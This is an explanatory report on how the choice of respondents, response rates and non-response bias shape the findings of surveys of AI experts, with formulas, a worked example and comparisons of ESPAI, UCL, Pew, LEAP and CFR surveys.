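# Who Answers Surveys of AI Experts, and How That Shapes the Results

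## How can the choice of who answers change what a survey finds?

In a survey of AI experts, the organisers choose a criterion for who knows the technology well, then ask people who meet it when machines will reach certain abilities, how dangerous the technology is, or what researchers and governments should do about it. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. A University College London team later surveyed the attitudes of more than 4,000 researchers, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Other surveys are much smaller. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, had 53 responses.

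Organisers differ on what the answers are good for. Grace and colleagues use them as one noisy input into judgements about the future, and warn that AI researchers may lack forecasting skill. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, values them as evidence of current perceptions of risk, not as predictions. Newspapers tend to be less careful. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of early January 2024 repeated the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

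That 5% was the median of 1,321 answers to one of several differently worded questions, and the question covered "severe disempowerment" of humanity as well as extinction. The "researchers" in the headlines were people who had published at one of six venues and accepted an invitation to take part. Other people can give a very different number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of the same question before the event began. Their mean was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers, and their median fell in the 40–60% band. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains part of the gap. The size of that part is unknown, because the organisers also changed the wording, offered bands instead of a free number, and asked more than two years later.

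It is hard to define who counts as an AI expert. A pollster who wants doctors' views can often start with a register of licensed doctors, but AI has no such register. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on its own survey of AI experts, the researcher Brian Kennedy says there is "no definitive source of the makeup of AI experts", so Pew presents the results as the views of only those who responded. Other fields have the same problem. *Who are our experts?* (2020), a study of a survey about trials held after armed conflicts, acknowledges that the true population of experts is unknown and notes that researchers often treat expert surveys as authoritative anyway.

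### From the population to the answers

The target population is everyone whose opinion a survey claims to describe, for example all people who build or study AI. The sampling frame is the list from which organisers invite people. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, require the frame to include the full target population. Any members of that population missing from the frame form the coverage gap. In this report, an engineer is someone whose main job is to build, deploy or maintain AI systems and not to publish research. If the frame is a list of published authors, engineers who have never published are in the coverage gap, and reminders cannot reach them because they only go to people on the list.

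The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. *Standard Definitions* (2023), the handbook of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives six ways to calculate it, which differ in how they treat partly completed questionnaires and people whose eligibility is unknown. Suppose organisers send 1,000 emails and 100 bounce, while 120 people finish the questionnaire and 30 stop partway. Counting only finished questionnaires against all 1,000 addresses gives a response rate of 12%. Including the partial ones and excluding the addresses that bounced gives 16.7%.

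Organisers sometimes do not know how many people they reached. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, reports a response rate of about 10%, but only the people who heard of the survey by email can be counted exactly. Recipients of the reliability and security survey may have forwarded it to experts whom the organisers had not recruited. The replies to that survey were also uneven across research areas, although the organisers had spread their invitations roughly evenly.

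Unit non-response occurs when an invited person does not take the survey, and item non-response occurs when someone takes it but skips a question or leaves before the end. Of the 111 experts just mentioned, 24 had left before the final third. A question can also have fewer answers because not everyone was asked it. Grace and colleagues gave most of their questions to random subsets of participants to keep the survey short, which is one reason the extinction question has 1,321 answers and not 2,778.

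Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, for reasons that may be related to their opinions. In *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, Bethlehem (2009) describes an extreme case, a 2005 Dutch literary prize decided by a public vote on a website. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% of them chose a new translation of the Bible that was not among the nominees. Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper had campaigned for it. An AI survey that sends personal invitations is much less exposed to a campaign, but each invited person still decides whether to answer, and the result depends on their reasons.

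### Two formulas for the error

Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. Its size follows from simple algebra, which Groves and Couper set out. Let organisers invite n people, of whom r respond and m do not. Write ȳᵣ for the respondents' average answer and ȳₘ for the average that the non-respondents would have given. The average for everyone invited is then (r/n)ȳᵣ + (m/n)ȳₘ. Subtracting this from ȳᵣ, the only average the organisers can see, leaves:

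bias = (m/n) × (ȳᵣ − ȳₘ)

The bias is the share of people who don't respond, multiplied by the difference in means (respondents' mean minus non-respondents' mean). For a yes-or-no question, the mean is the share who say yes.

Groves and Couper apply the formula to invented figures for spending on clothes, where respondents spend $201 on average. If 5% of the sample don't respond and those people spend an average of $228, the survey's estimate is $1.35 too low. If they spend $501, it is $15 too low. With 40% not responding, the two errors grow to $10.80 and $120. A survey with a 95% response rate can therefore be further from the truth ($15) than one with a 60% rate ($10.80), if its few non-respondents differ enough from its respondents.

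A coverage gap produces an error of the same form. Bethlehem derives it for web surveys, which people without internet access cannot answer. The bias is their share of the target population multiplied by the difference in mean between people with and without access. In a survey of AI experts, the same formula applies to experts who are not on the list. The coverage and non-response errors can add up or cancel, but organisers cannot control which.

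The first formula treats people as fixed types, answerers and non-answerers. In practice the same person may ignore one invitation and accept another, depending on the topic, the length or how busy the week is. The second formula therefore gives each person a probability p of responding. Koch and Blohm (2016), in *Nonresponse Bias*, a guideline for survey researchers, state it as follows, with y for the person's opinion and p̄ for the average response probability:

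bias ≈ Cov(p, y) / p̄

The covariance, Cov(p, y), measures how much p and y vary together. It is positive if people with a high y are more inclined to respond, negative if they are less inclined, and zero if opinion and willingness to respond are unrelated. If it is zero, there is no bias, however few people answer.

Koch and Blohm distinguish two ways the covariance can arise. The thing measured may itself affect the response, as when poor readers avoid a written survey of literacy. Or a third factor may affect both, as when an interest in politics makes people more likely to vote and to answer a survey about voting. Both could plausibly happen in surveys about AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, quotes a keynote speaker from a 2011 conference who "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire"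 and complained that it ignored the failure of all work in AI. In this case, the speaker's opinion was the reason for not responding. An interest in AI safety could be a third factor, since it might make people both more worried and more willing to answer a survey about their worries.

Because p̄ is in the denominator, a given covariance produces more bias when fewer people respond. Bethlehem also shows that the bias cannot exceed the standard deviation of the opinion (its typical spread around the mean) multiplied by √(1/p̄ − 1). This multiplier is 0.65 at a 70% response rate and 3 at 10%. Bethlehem calculates a multiplier of 8.61 for a Dutch web survey that was open to anyone and completed by some 170,000 people, about 1.3% of the country's adults. The actual bias is usually far smaller than these limits, but they show why a survey of 170,000 volunteers can be less accurate than a modest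 random sample.

### What a response rate can and cannot prove

A survey's response rate determines only one of the two factors in the first formula, so a rate of 10% does not by itself show that the results are biased. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), falling response rates have increased the potential for bias, but not necessarily the bias itself.

*The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) provides the main evidence. It gathered 59 studies designed to measure nonresponse bias and found, across 959 estimates, very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the size of the error. An earlier meta-analysis by Groves, cited by Koch and Blohm, helps to explain this. It found that much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey, where the response rate is the same. The same AI survey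 could therefore give sound forecasts of dates but badly biased figures on risk, or the reverse.

The finding is famous but not fully settled. In *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias* (2017), Brick and Tourangeau reanalyzed the same data. According to the blog *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017), they treated the 959 estimates as 59 clusters, one for each survey, and gave each survey a composite bias score. The results depended somewhat on how they built the score.

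Direct comparisons support Groves and Peytcheva's finding. The National Research Council describes a test in which Pew ran its usual five-day poll, with a 25% response rate, alongside a slower and more rigorous one that reached 50%. The two gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven. Koch and Blohm report similar results for a German social survey at response rates of 40% and 63%. These results are only partly reassuring, because the comparisons did not test response rates near 10% and could not include people who refused both times.

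Surveys of volunteering are a clear counter-example. The National Research Council notes that people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, so American surveys with low response rates tend to overestimate how many people volunteer. The overestimate probably grew as response rates fell, and it may have hidden a real decline in volunteering. The usual statistical corrections cannot remove this bias, because it also appears within each demographic group. A survey about AI is arguably closer to this case than to a general opinion poll, because interest in the subject is a natural reason to accept the invitation.

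Koch and Blohm conclude that no response rate short of nearly 100% guarantees that a survey is safe from bias, but that a low rate alone, however low, is not enough reason to reject a survey. The United States government sensibly treats a low rate as a reason to investigate, requiring its agencies to analyse possible bias whenever they expect fewer than 80% of the people sampled to respond.

### A worked example

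Suppose the target population is 1,000 people, all on the list and all invited. Of these, 300 are engineers, 40% of whom hold some view X, and 700 are academics, 60% of whom hold it. Then 120 + 420 = 540 people hold X, so the true figure is 54%.

In Case A, willingness to respond depends on profession, with 10% of engineers and 20% of academics answering. In Case B, it depends on opinion, not profession, with 20% of people who hold X answering and 10% of everyone else.

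| | Invited | Hold X | Case A: respond | Case A: respondents holding X | Case B: respond | Case B: respondents holding X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 300 | 120 | 30 | 12 | 42 | 24 |
| Academics | 700 | 420 | 140 | 84 | 112 | 84 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 540 (54%) | 170 | 96 (56.5%) | 154 | 108 (70.1%) |

The survey finds that 56.5% hold X in Case A and 70.1% in Case B. Both formulas reproduce the errors in these estimates. In Case B, 84.6% do not respond, and 51.1% of the nonrespondents hold X, so the bias is 0.846 × (70.1 − 51.1), or about 16 points. Dividing the covariance (0.0248) by the average response probability (0.154) also gives about 16 points. For Case A, both formulas give 2.5 points.

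The two response rates are nearly the same, 17% and 15.4%, and in both cases one group is twice as willing as the other. The errors differ so much because profession is only loosely tied to X. Even if not a single engineer had answered in Case A, the survey would have found 60%, the academics' own figure, and been 6 points out. Selection by opinion has no such ceiling, since it acts on the very thing the survey measures. It takes little of it to match Case A, either. If holders of X answered at 11% and others at 10%, the survey would find 56.4%, almost the same error as when engineers respond half as often as academics. (Had engineers and academics disagreed far more sharply about X, profession would of course have mattered more.)

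More of the usual effort would not correct the error in Case B. Doubling everyone's willingness to respond, to 40% and 20%, would raise the response rate to 30.8%, but the survey would still find 70.1%. Inviting 100,000 people with the same habits instead of 1,000 would shrink the margin of error to under a percentage point, but the estimate would still be wrong.

A careful organiser would compare the respondents with the population on whatever is known about both. This check would reveal a problem in Case A, where engineers are 30% of the population but only 18% of respondents. It could easily miss the problem in Case B, where the error is more than six times as large, because engineers are 27% of respondents, a shortfall that chance alone could easily produce. Weighting the answers to restore the right mix of professions would remove the error in Case A completely but move the Case B result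 only from 70.1% to 69.6%. In a study of real surveys, *Using Variation in Response Rates of Demographic Subgroups*, Peytcheva and Groves (2009) found that bias in demographic characteristics did not predict bias in the answers the surveys were meant to collect.

To tell Case B from an accurate 70%, organisers need to learn something about the opinions of people who didn't respond, and those people are hard to persuade to answer. After the keynote speaker refused, the organisers of that survey picked 28 non-respondents at random and sent them personal emails urging them to answer, explaining that this would help measure bias. Three replied and 25 did not. None of the three expected high-level machine intelligence later than the average of their group, so the organisers found no support for the worry that sceptics had stayed away, though they said the sample was too small to settle the question.

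## Who gets invited to surveys of AI experts?

There is no register of AI experts, so organisers have to build their invitation lists from other sources. Most use published papers, while others use conference programmes, a society's members, their own contacts, or the staff pages of companies and think tanks. Each source makes some people easy to find and others very hard to find.

### Lists of published authors

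ESPAI chooses whom to invite based on their publications. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to invite everyone who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The list had about 21,800 names. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, so about 3,300 people, or about 15% of the list, never received an invitation. Of those who did, 2,778 answered.

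A single co-authored paper is enough to qualify, so the list includes doctoral students, famous professors, and company researchers who publish. It misses people who publish elsewhere or who last published two years earlier, people whose employers keep their work secret, and most engineers. The 2022 round used only NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people took part. The organisers added four venues in 2023, and respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. This is good evidence that the choice among leading venues matters little, but it does not extend to people who publish at none of them.

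O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL invited a wider range of researchers. They collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, an online repository where researchers share papers, often before peer review. These articles had 165,226 authors. The team picked 99,516 of them at random and sent each an invitation and two reminders over about a month in the summer of 2024. They offered no payment. They preferred arXiv to an index of journals because researchers in companies and the public sector also use it, and 23% of their respondents worked in industry or government.

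A broad list misses fewer members of the target population than a narrow one, but it also includes some people who arguably don't belong to it. The arXiv categories include scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. Three-quarters of respondents said that their job mostly involves AI, but 4.7% said "slightly" and 32 people said "not at all". Like ESPAI's list, the UCL list includes only people who have written a paper. The papers and the questionnaire were only in English, so researchers who work in other languages had little chance to take part.

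Bao and colleagues (2025) built their list from Web of Science, which mainly indexes journals, and invited only corresponding authors, the people a paper names as its contacts. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the survey had 2,352 responses and a response rate of 8%, which implies roughly 29,000 invitations. Journals are an odd source for a list of AI researchers, who publish much of their work at conferences. Co-authors who had never been the contact for a paper could not be invited.

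O'Donovan and colleagues compare this 8% with their own 7.6% and conclude that inviting all authors, not just corresponding ones, seems to have made a negligible difference to the response rate. The comparison is weak because the two surveys also used different indexes and asked different questions, and they may have counted responses differently.

### Conferences, societies and personal contacts

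Pew Research Center wanted a more varied group, so its researchers compiled a list of everyone who had presented or published at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024 (*Methodology*, 2025). The conferences include NeurIPS and AAAI, but also trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit, meetings on AI in government, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. A speaker at a business summit may never have written a paper, so this list can include practitioners whom ESPAI and UCL miss. It still leaves out the many people who build AI systems but never present or publish at a conference.

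Pew limited the survey to people living in the United States so that it could compare them with the American public. Brian Kennedy explains in Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* that the team also tried to reach women and Black and Hispanic experts, who are under-represented in computing jobs, so it included affinity groups that meet at NeurIPS, such as Black in AI and Women in ML.

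Pew identified 8,377 people and found email addresses for 7,933. The first 600 invitations, sent in August 2024, produced very few completed questionnaires. Pew then waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation to stress the importance of the topic, and tested a $25 gift card by offering it to half of a group of 400 people. Pew included the card in the final design, and after three reminders the sample reached 1,013, or 12.8% of the people emailed. Another 29 people opened the survey but lived abroad or did no work related to AI.

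Pew leaves the results unweighted and calls them "only representative of the views of those who responded", but it still publishes a margin of sampling error of 3.1 percentage points. Such a margin measures how much results vary by chance when a sample is drawn at random, whereas Pew emailed everyone whose address it could find. The margin doesn't account for people who missed the 21 conferences or ignored the email.

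Researchers can recruit experts from a learned society's membership list. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the society behind the AAAI conference. Recruiting this way is cheap and reaches people with a lasting commitment to the field, but it leaves out everyone who has not joined. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how many members were invited, so readers can't calculate the response rate, which would be 47.5% if 1,000 were invited but only 4.75% if 10,000 were.

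When a survey needs specialists, organisers often choose them by name. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) wanted people who could judge 27 safety measures against risks ranging from cyberattacks to discrimination. They compiled a list of 303 people from Google Scholar searches, papers they considered influential, peer recommendations and their own professional networks, and contacted them by email and social media. Seventy-six (25%) answered.

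The paper defines its target population as these 303 experts. By that definition there is no coverage gap, but the survey describes the opinions of those 303 people, not those of experts in general. The organisers' position and contacts shape such a list, so another team would have written a different one. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and AI safety specialists made up 36% of the names, more than any other specialism. That share may be reasonable for a survey about safety measures.

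The 2025 survey of research priorities in reliability and security used a stricter rule to choose most of the people it invited. Its organisers had divided the subject into 105 research areas, each illustrated by key publications, and they invited the first authors of those publications and some of the co-authors. They found more people through further literature searches and suggestions from specialists. They wrote to 470 people on 21 December 2024, four days before Christmas, and to 45 more in February, in areas with few replies.

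Of the 515 people invited, 53 answered, and each rated only the areas they knew. *Expert Survey* therefore ranks some areas based on very few opinions. The top-ranked area, how new abilities emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. The number of ratings per area is a better guide to this ranking's reliability than the total of 53 respondents.

### Foreign-policy experts

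The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, surveyed a different kind of expert between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses to questions about who will be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035 and whether countries will agree on rules for it. CFR recruited respondents by emailing its individual and corporate members and the members of the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes around the world. Brandt and Segal don't say how many people were emailed, so readers can't calculate a response rate.

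CFR's summary calls the respondents "foreign policy experts", a description worth keeping when quoting the results. On a scale of one to five, 39% rated their familiarity with technical developments in AI at four or five, and 27% rated it at one or two. For international relations, 73% chose four or five. Only 10% worked for an AI lab or infrastructure company. The group is well suited to questions about treaties, but less obviously suited to predicting how many countries will be able to build frontier models.

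Fewer people also answer the later parts of the survey. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, has four sections and takes 10 to 12 minutes. The headline estimates come at the start and an optional personal profile comes at the end. Of the 362 respondents, 119 stopped after the second section. Only 232 filled in at least part of the profile, so the age, profession and country of more than a third of the sample are unknown.

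Among respondents who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older and 1% were under 35. Brandt and Segal report that 46% of respondents expect frontier AI to stay in the hands of a few actors, while 54% expect it to spread to dozens. The share expecting concentration was 61% among the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 53% among the 64 aged 50 to 64, and 32% among the 95 aged 65 or older. Without the oldest group, it would have been 57%. The same questions, sent to an organisation with younger members, could easily have found a majority expecting concentration.

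### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute signs experts up to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and sends them new forecasting questions about once a month, whereas the surveys described so far recruit people for one questionnaire. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, in which 339 experts completed at least one survey. The researchers sought prominent people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and divided them into computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists.

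The organisers made a separate list for each group. For computer scientists, they began with the 200 most-cited authors in a large academic database, 100 highly cited authors at earlier stages of their careers, and the lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at NeurIPS and ICLR. For economists, they used citation rankings and the members of an existing panel of leading American economists. For policy researchers, they picked up to five people at random from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes. They also added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

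Finding people in industry took more work. The organisers found 209 people by looking up core contributors to models from 20 leading labs. They then searched Crunchbase, a business database, for engineering and research staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, which is one of the few ways to find engineers who have never published or given a talk. They had hoped for 550 names and found 370, partly because Crunchbase had no contact details for ten of the thirty largest companies. Labs also differ in how many contributors they name. Even when a survey is designed to include industry, who gets invited therefore depends on which companies are open about their staff.

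Too few people enrolled at first, so the organisers extended the lists to about 4,000 names. They also asked invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with, two they expected to disagree with, and anyone else they wanted to suggest. These recommendations led to 172 more invitations. Asking for people they disagree with is sensible because experts may well otherwise recommend people who think as they do, but it works only if invitees know such people well enough to name them.

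The panel has 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Murphy and colleagues give each of the four groups a quarter of the weight, so the "median expert" in their results depends partly on that choice. They also weight respondents to match the original invitees on age, experience, education and several other traits. This can correct for some uneven enrolment, but not for the absence of people who weren't on the original lists.

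Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of about twelve surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. Membership lasts long enough for the organisers to follow the same people over time. In the eighth round, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the organisers repeated a question from the first round about AI's impact on society by 2040. A change in the median between two rounds may come partly from members who left or skipped a round, so the safest comparison uses only people who answered both times.

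The table compares the surveys. The last column gives the published sample divided by the number of people invited, even where the organisers report a different rate. A dash means no count of invitations is available.

| Survey | Who received invitations | Invited | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 20,066 | 2,778 | 13.8% |
| UCL, 2024 | Authors of preprints | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% |
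| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | Corresponding authors, mostly of journal papers | about 29,000 | 2,352 | 8% |
| Pew, 2024 | Authors and presenters at 21 conferences, US only | 7,933 | 1,013 | 12.8% |
| AAAI | Members of the society | – | 475 | – |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | Specialists chosen by name | 303 | 76 | 25.1% |
| *Expert Survey*, 2024–25 | Authors of key papers, plus suggestions | 515 | 53 | 10.3% |
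| CFR, 2026 | Members of CFR and partner institutes | – | 362 | – |
| LEAP, 2025 | Prominent people in four fields, plus referrals | about 4,000 | 339 | about 8% |

The highest share belongs to the shortest list, which is not surprising, as people are more likely to answer someone they know.

### One survey, several response rates

The UCL survey has at least three defensible response rates. Of the 99,516 people emailed, 7,595 started the questionnaire (7.6%) and 5,318 completed it (5.3%). The team then kept only the completed questionnaires with a "yes" on the consent form, which left 4,260 (4.3%). O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods puts the UCL rate at 4%, presumably from the last of these counts, and cites it as one reason to think ESPAI's methodology is better.

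For their response rate, O'Donovan and colleagues cite the sixth AAPOR formula, which counts partly completed questionnaires as responses. In an unrelated expert survey in five countries, described on the page *Sample characteristics*, including 102 partial questionnaires along with the 96 complete ones raised the response rate from 15.4% to 31.8%. However, that survey counted people who broke off without leaving any data as non-respondents. The UCL figure counts everyone who started, probably including some who looked at the opening page and left, so 7.6% is best read as an upper limit.

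ESPAI's response rate is usually given as 15%, which is 2,778 responses divided by 18,459 working addresses. This isn't directly comparable to UCL's 4%, because only ESPAI's rate counts people who did not finish, and only UCL's counts dead addresses. The next table compares the two surveys using the same definition.

| What counts as a response | UCL, of 99,516 emailed | ESPAI, of 20,066 emailed | ESPAI, of 18,459 working addresses |
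|---|---|---|---|
| Opened or started | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) | 17.7% |
| Answered | – | 2,778 (13.8%) | 15.0% |
| Finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) | 14.4% |
| Finished and gave consent | 4,260 (4.3%) | – | – |

AI Impacts is right that ESPAI had a higher response rate than UCL's survey, but the lead is smaller than the quoted figures suggest. Those figures, 15% and 4%, imply that ESPAI's rate was nearly four times UCL's, when it was about two and a half times as high for finished questionnaires and just over twice as high for started ones. Dead addresses probably account for a little more of the gap. If 8% of UCL's emails bounced, the same share as ESPAI's, UCL's completion rate would rise from 5.3% to 5.8%. The true share of dead addresses may well be higher, since some of the papers were four years old.

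How the response rate is defined can change the figure much more than this. For its survey of the American public, which ran alongside its expert survey, Pew Research Center reports a response rate of 91%, because 5,410 of the 5,961 panel members it asked took part. Pew also reports a cumulative rate of 3%, which accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. The 3% is more comparable to the 12.8% for experts, yet Pew treats only the public survey as representative, because it recruits the public panel from a random sample of home addresses and can check it against the census. Neither is possible for AI experts.

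LEAP's response rates need the same care because LEAP is a panel. Readers could infer little about the roughly 4,000 people on the original lists from a high response rate among its 339 members in any one month.

These calculations assume that organisers know how many people they invited, which they no longer do once people share the link openly. Suppose a team emails 500 experts and 50 answer, a rate of 10%. Some of them post the link in group chats and on social media, where 2,000 others see it and 30 more people answer. The team now has 80 responses from the 2,500 people who saw the invitation, a rate of 3.2%, but dividing by the original 500 gives 16%. In practice, the team does not know how many others saw the link, and may not be able to tell which 30 answers came from outside the list.

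Sharing a survey link also changes who is in the sample, because the link spreads through the networks of people who cared enough to pass it on. Researchers can avoid this problem when contacting people through social media by writing to named individuals, as Uuk and colleagues did. Their response rate of 76 out of 303 is accurate as long as nobody forwarded the questionnaire. LEAP's organisers asked invitees to suggest other people and sent those invitations themselves, so they know that referrals added exactly 172 invitations.

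## Which invited experts answer less often?

Organisers who email a survey to a list of named people know who didn't answer. They can't tell what those people think, but they can look them up. The organisers of three large surveys of AI researchers have done this, comparing the people who answered with a random sample of those who didn't.

The first survey was the 2016 round of ESPAI, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The organisers invited 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 21% responded. A partly different team ran the second survey in 2019, with 524 responses from later authors at the same conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports its forecasts. The third was the 2023 round of ESPAI.

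### How the comparison works

The organisers take a random sample of the people who didn't reply and look up each one on academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. They record the person's gender, employer, citations, the year they started a PhD and where they took their first degree. They look up respondents in the same way, so that mistakes in the public record should affect both groups alike. If a trait is rarer among respondents than among people who didn't reply, people with that trait are less likely to answer.

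The 2016 comparison covered 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents. The paper reports only 352 responses, so the 406 probably include people who started the survey but didn't finish it. The 2019 comparison covered 524 respondents and 446 non-respondents, and the 2023 comparison covered 369 and 589. If each group has about 400 people and 30% of them have a trait, a difference between the groups of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

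The records are also incomplete. In 2019 the organisers could not find citation counts for 17% of people or graduation dates for 21%. In 2016 they could not establish the gender of 5.8% of non-respondents, compared with 2.7% of respondents, which suggests that less information is available online about people who don't answer surveys. A person's origin is inferred from where they took their first degree, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this can be wrong up to 20% of the time.

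| | 2016: answered | 2016: did not | 2019: answered | 2019: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | – | – |
| Mean h-index | – | – | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Years since starting PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 | – | – |
| Now studying for a PhD | – | – | 33% | 20% |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | about 9% | about 11% |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 39% | 43% |
| Work in academia | – | – | 80% | 68% |
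| Work in industry | – | – | 35% | 36% |

### Senior researchers and company staff

The clearest pattern is that established researchers answer less often. In 2016, respondents had on average 40% fewer citations than non-respondents and two and a half years' less experience, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues call the 2016 differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin small, which is fair for country of origin but not for citations or seniority. A few very famous people can distort average citation counts. Averaging the logarithms of the counts reduces their influence, and respondents are still about 39% lower in both 2016 and 2019.

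The 2019 comparison also used the h-index, which is 20 for someone with 20 papers that each have at least 20 citations. Respondents had a lower h-index and were more often doctoral students or academics. These traits overlap, since most students are academics with few citations. When Zhang and colleagues analysed all the traits together, people with a low h-index and people with an academic job were still more likely to answer, but being a student no longer made a clear difference. In *Skilled and Mobile*, a study of immigration preferences based on the same survey, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) add that a skew towards academics seems to be common in surveys of AI talent.

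The surveys seem to disagree about whether people in industry answer less often. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest gap they measured. In 2019 the two shares were almost equal, at 35% and 36%.

The way the surveys counted people may explain this. The 2019 shares for academia and industry add up to 115% for respondents and 104% for non-respondents, so some people had jobs in both, and they were apparently more common among respondents. People with no academic job made up 20% of respondents and 32% of non-respondents, a ratio of 63%, which is close to the 61% from 2023. If the 2023 survey listed most people under a single employer, the two surveys agree that people who work entirely outside universities answer less often. Researchers with jobs in both academia and industry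 seem to respond about as often as other academics.

The 61% describes only industry researchers, since engineers who do not publish were never on the list.

### What the 2023 ratios compare

The 2023 paper uses two different measures to show how often four groups responded. For industry staff (61%) and women (66%), it divides the group's share of respondents by its share of non-respondents. For people with at least 1,000 citations (69%) and people in Asia (84%), it divides the group's response rate by the rate for everyone invited. The first two figures need converting before they can be compared with the other two.

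Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people and 15% answer, giving 1,500 respondents and 8,500 non-respondents. If 20% of the non-respondents work in industry, that is 1,700 people. The industry share among respondents is 61% of that 20%, or 12.2%, which is 183 people. So 183 of the 1,883 invited industry staff answered, a response rate of 9.7%, or 65% of the overall rate. The 20% is invented, but any other starting share also gives 65%. In general, if k is a group's share of respondents divided by its share of non-respondents, and r is the overall response rate, then the group's response rate divided by the overall rate is k / (rk + 1 − r).

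| Group, 2023 | Figure in the paper | Response rate relative to everyone invited | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in industry | 61% | 65% | 9.7% |
| Women | 66% | 70% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 69% | 69% | 10.4% |
| In Asia | 84% | 84% | 12.6% |

The conversion changes little here because so few people answered that the non-respondents are nearly the whole list. At a response rate of 60%, a ratio of 61% would become 80%. The converted figures show that women and highly cited researchers were both less likely than average to answer, by about the same amount. Industry researchers were about a third less likely to answer than the average person invited, so the paper's summary that most groups responded at similar rates seems to overstate the similarity.

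About one in ten industry staff answered. Readers often misread the 61% figure as this response rate, or as the share of respondents who worked in industry, but neither is close to 61%.

### Women and researchers from Asia

Women were less common among respondents in all three surveys, and that agreement is better evidence than any one survey. Only the 2016 gap is clearly more than chance. About one person in ten in the 2023 comparison was a woman, so the 369 respondents probably included only about 30 women. With so few, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 100%.

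The gap for Asia is smaller. In both 2016 and 2019, the share of people with a first degree from Asia was about four percentage points lower among respondents than among non-respondents, a difference that could be due to chance.

A larger gap appeared in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues went back to the people who had answered in 2016. Of the 352 they contacted, 84 replied. Among those who replied, 14% had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. The difference was no longer significant once the team took other traits into account, but when researchers survey the same experts repeatedly, a small imbalance in the first round can grow in the next.

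### Do the missing groups think differently?

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that, of the traits they had looked up, only gender and the region of a person's first degree were related to opinions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI is their term for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. There was a similar gap in 2016, when people with Asian degrees forecast HLMI in 30 years and those with North American degrees forecast it in 74. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also found shorter timelines among people with Asian degrees. They reported a 49% difference from North Americans, but their coefficient of −0.47 on a logarithmic scale implies about 38%. They ask anyone citing the result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after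 correcting for the number of traits they tested.

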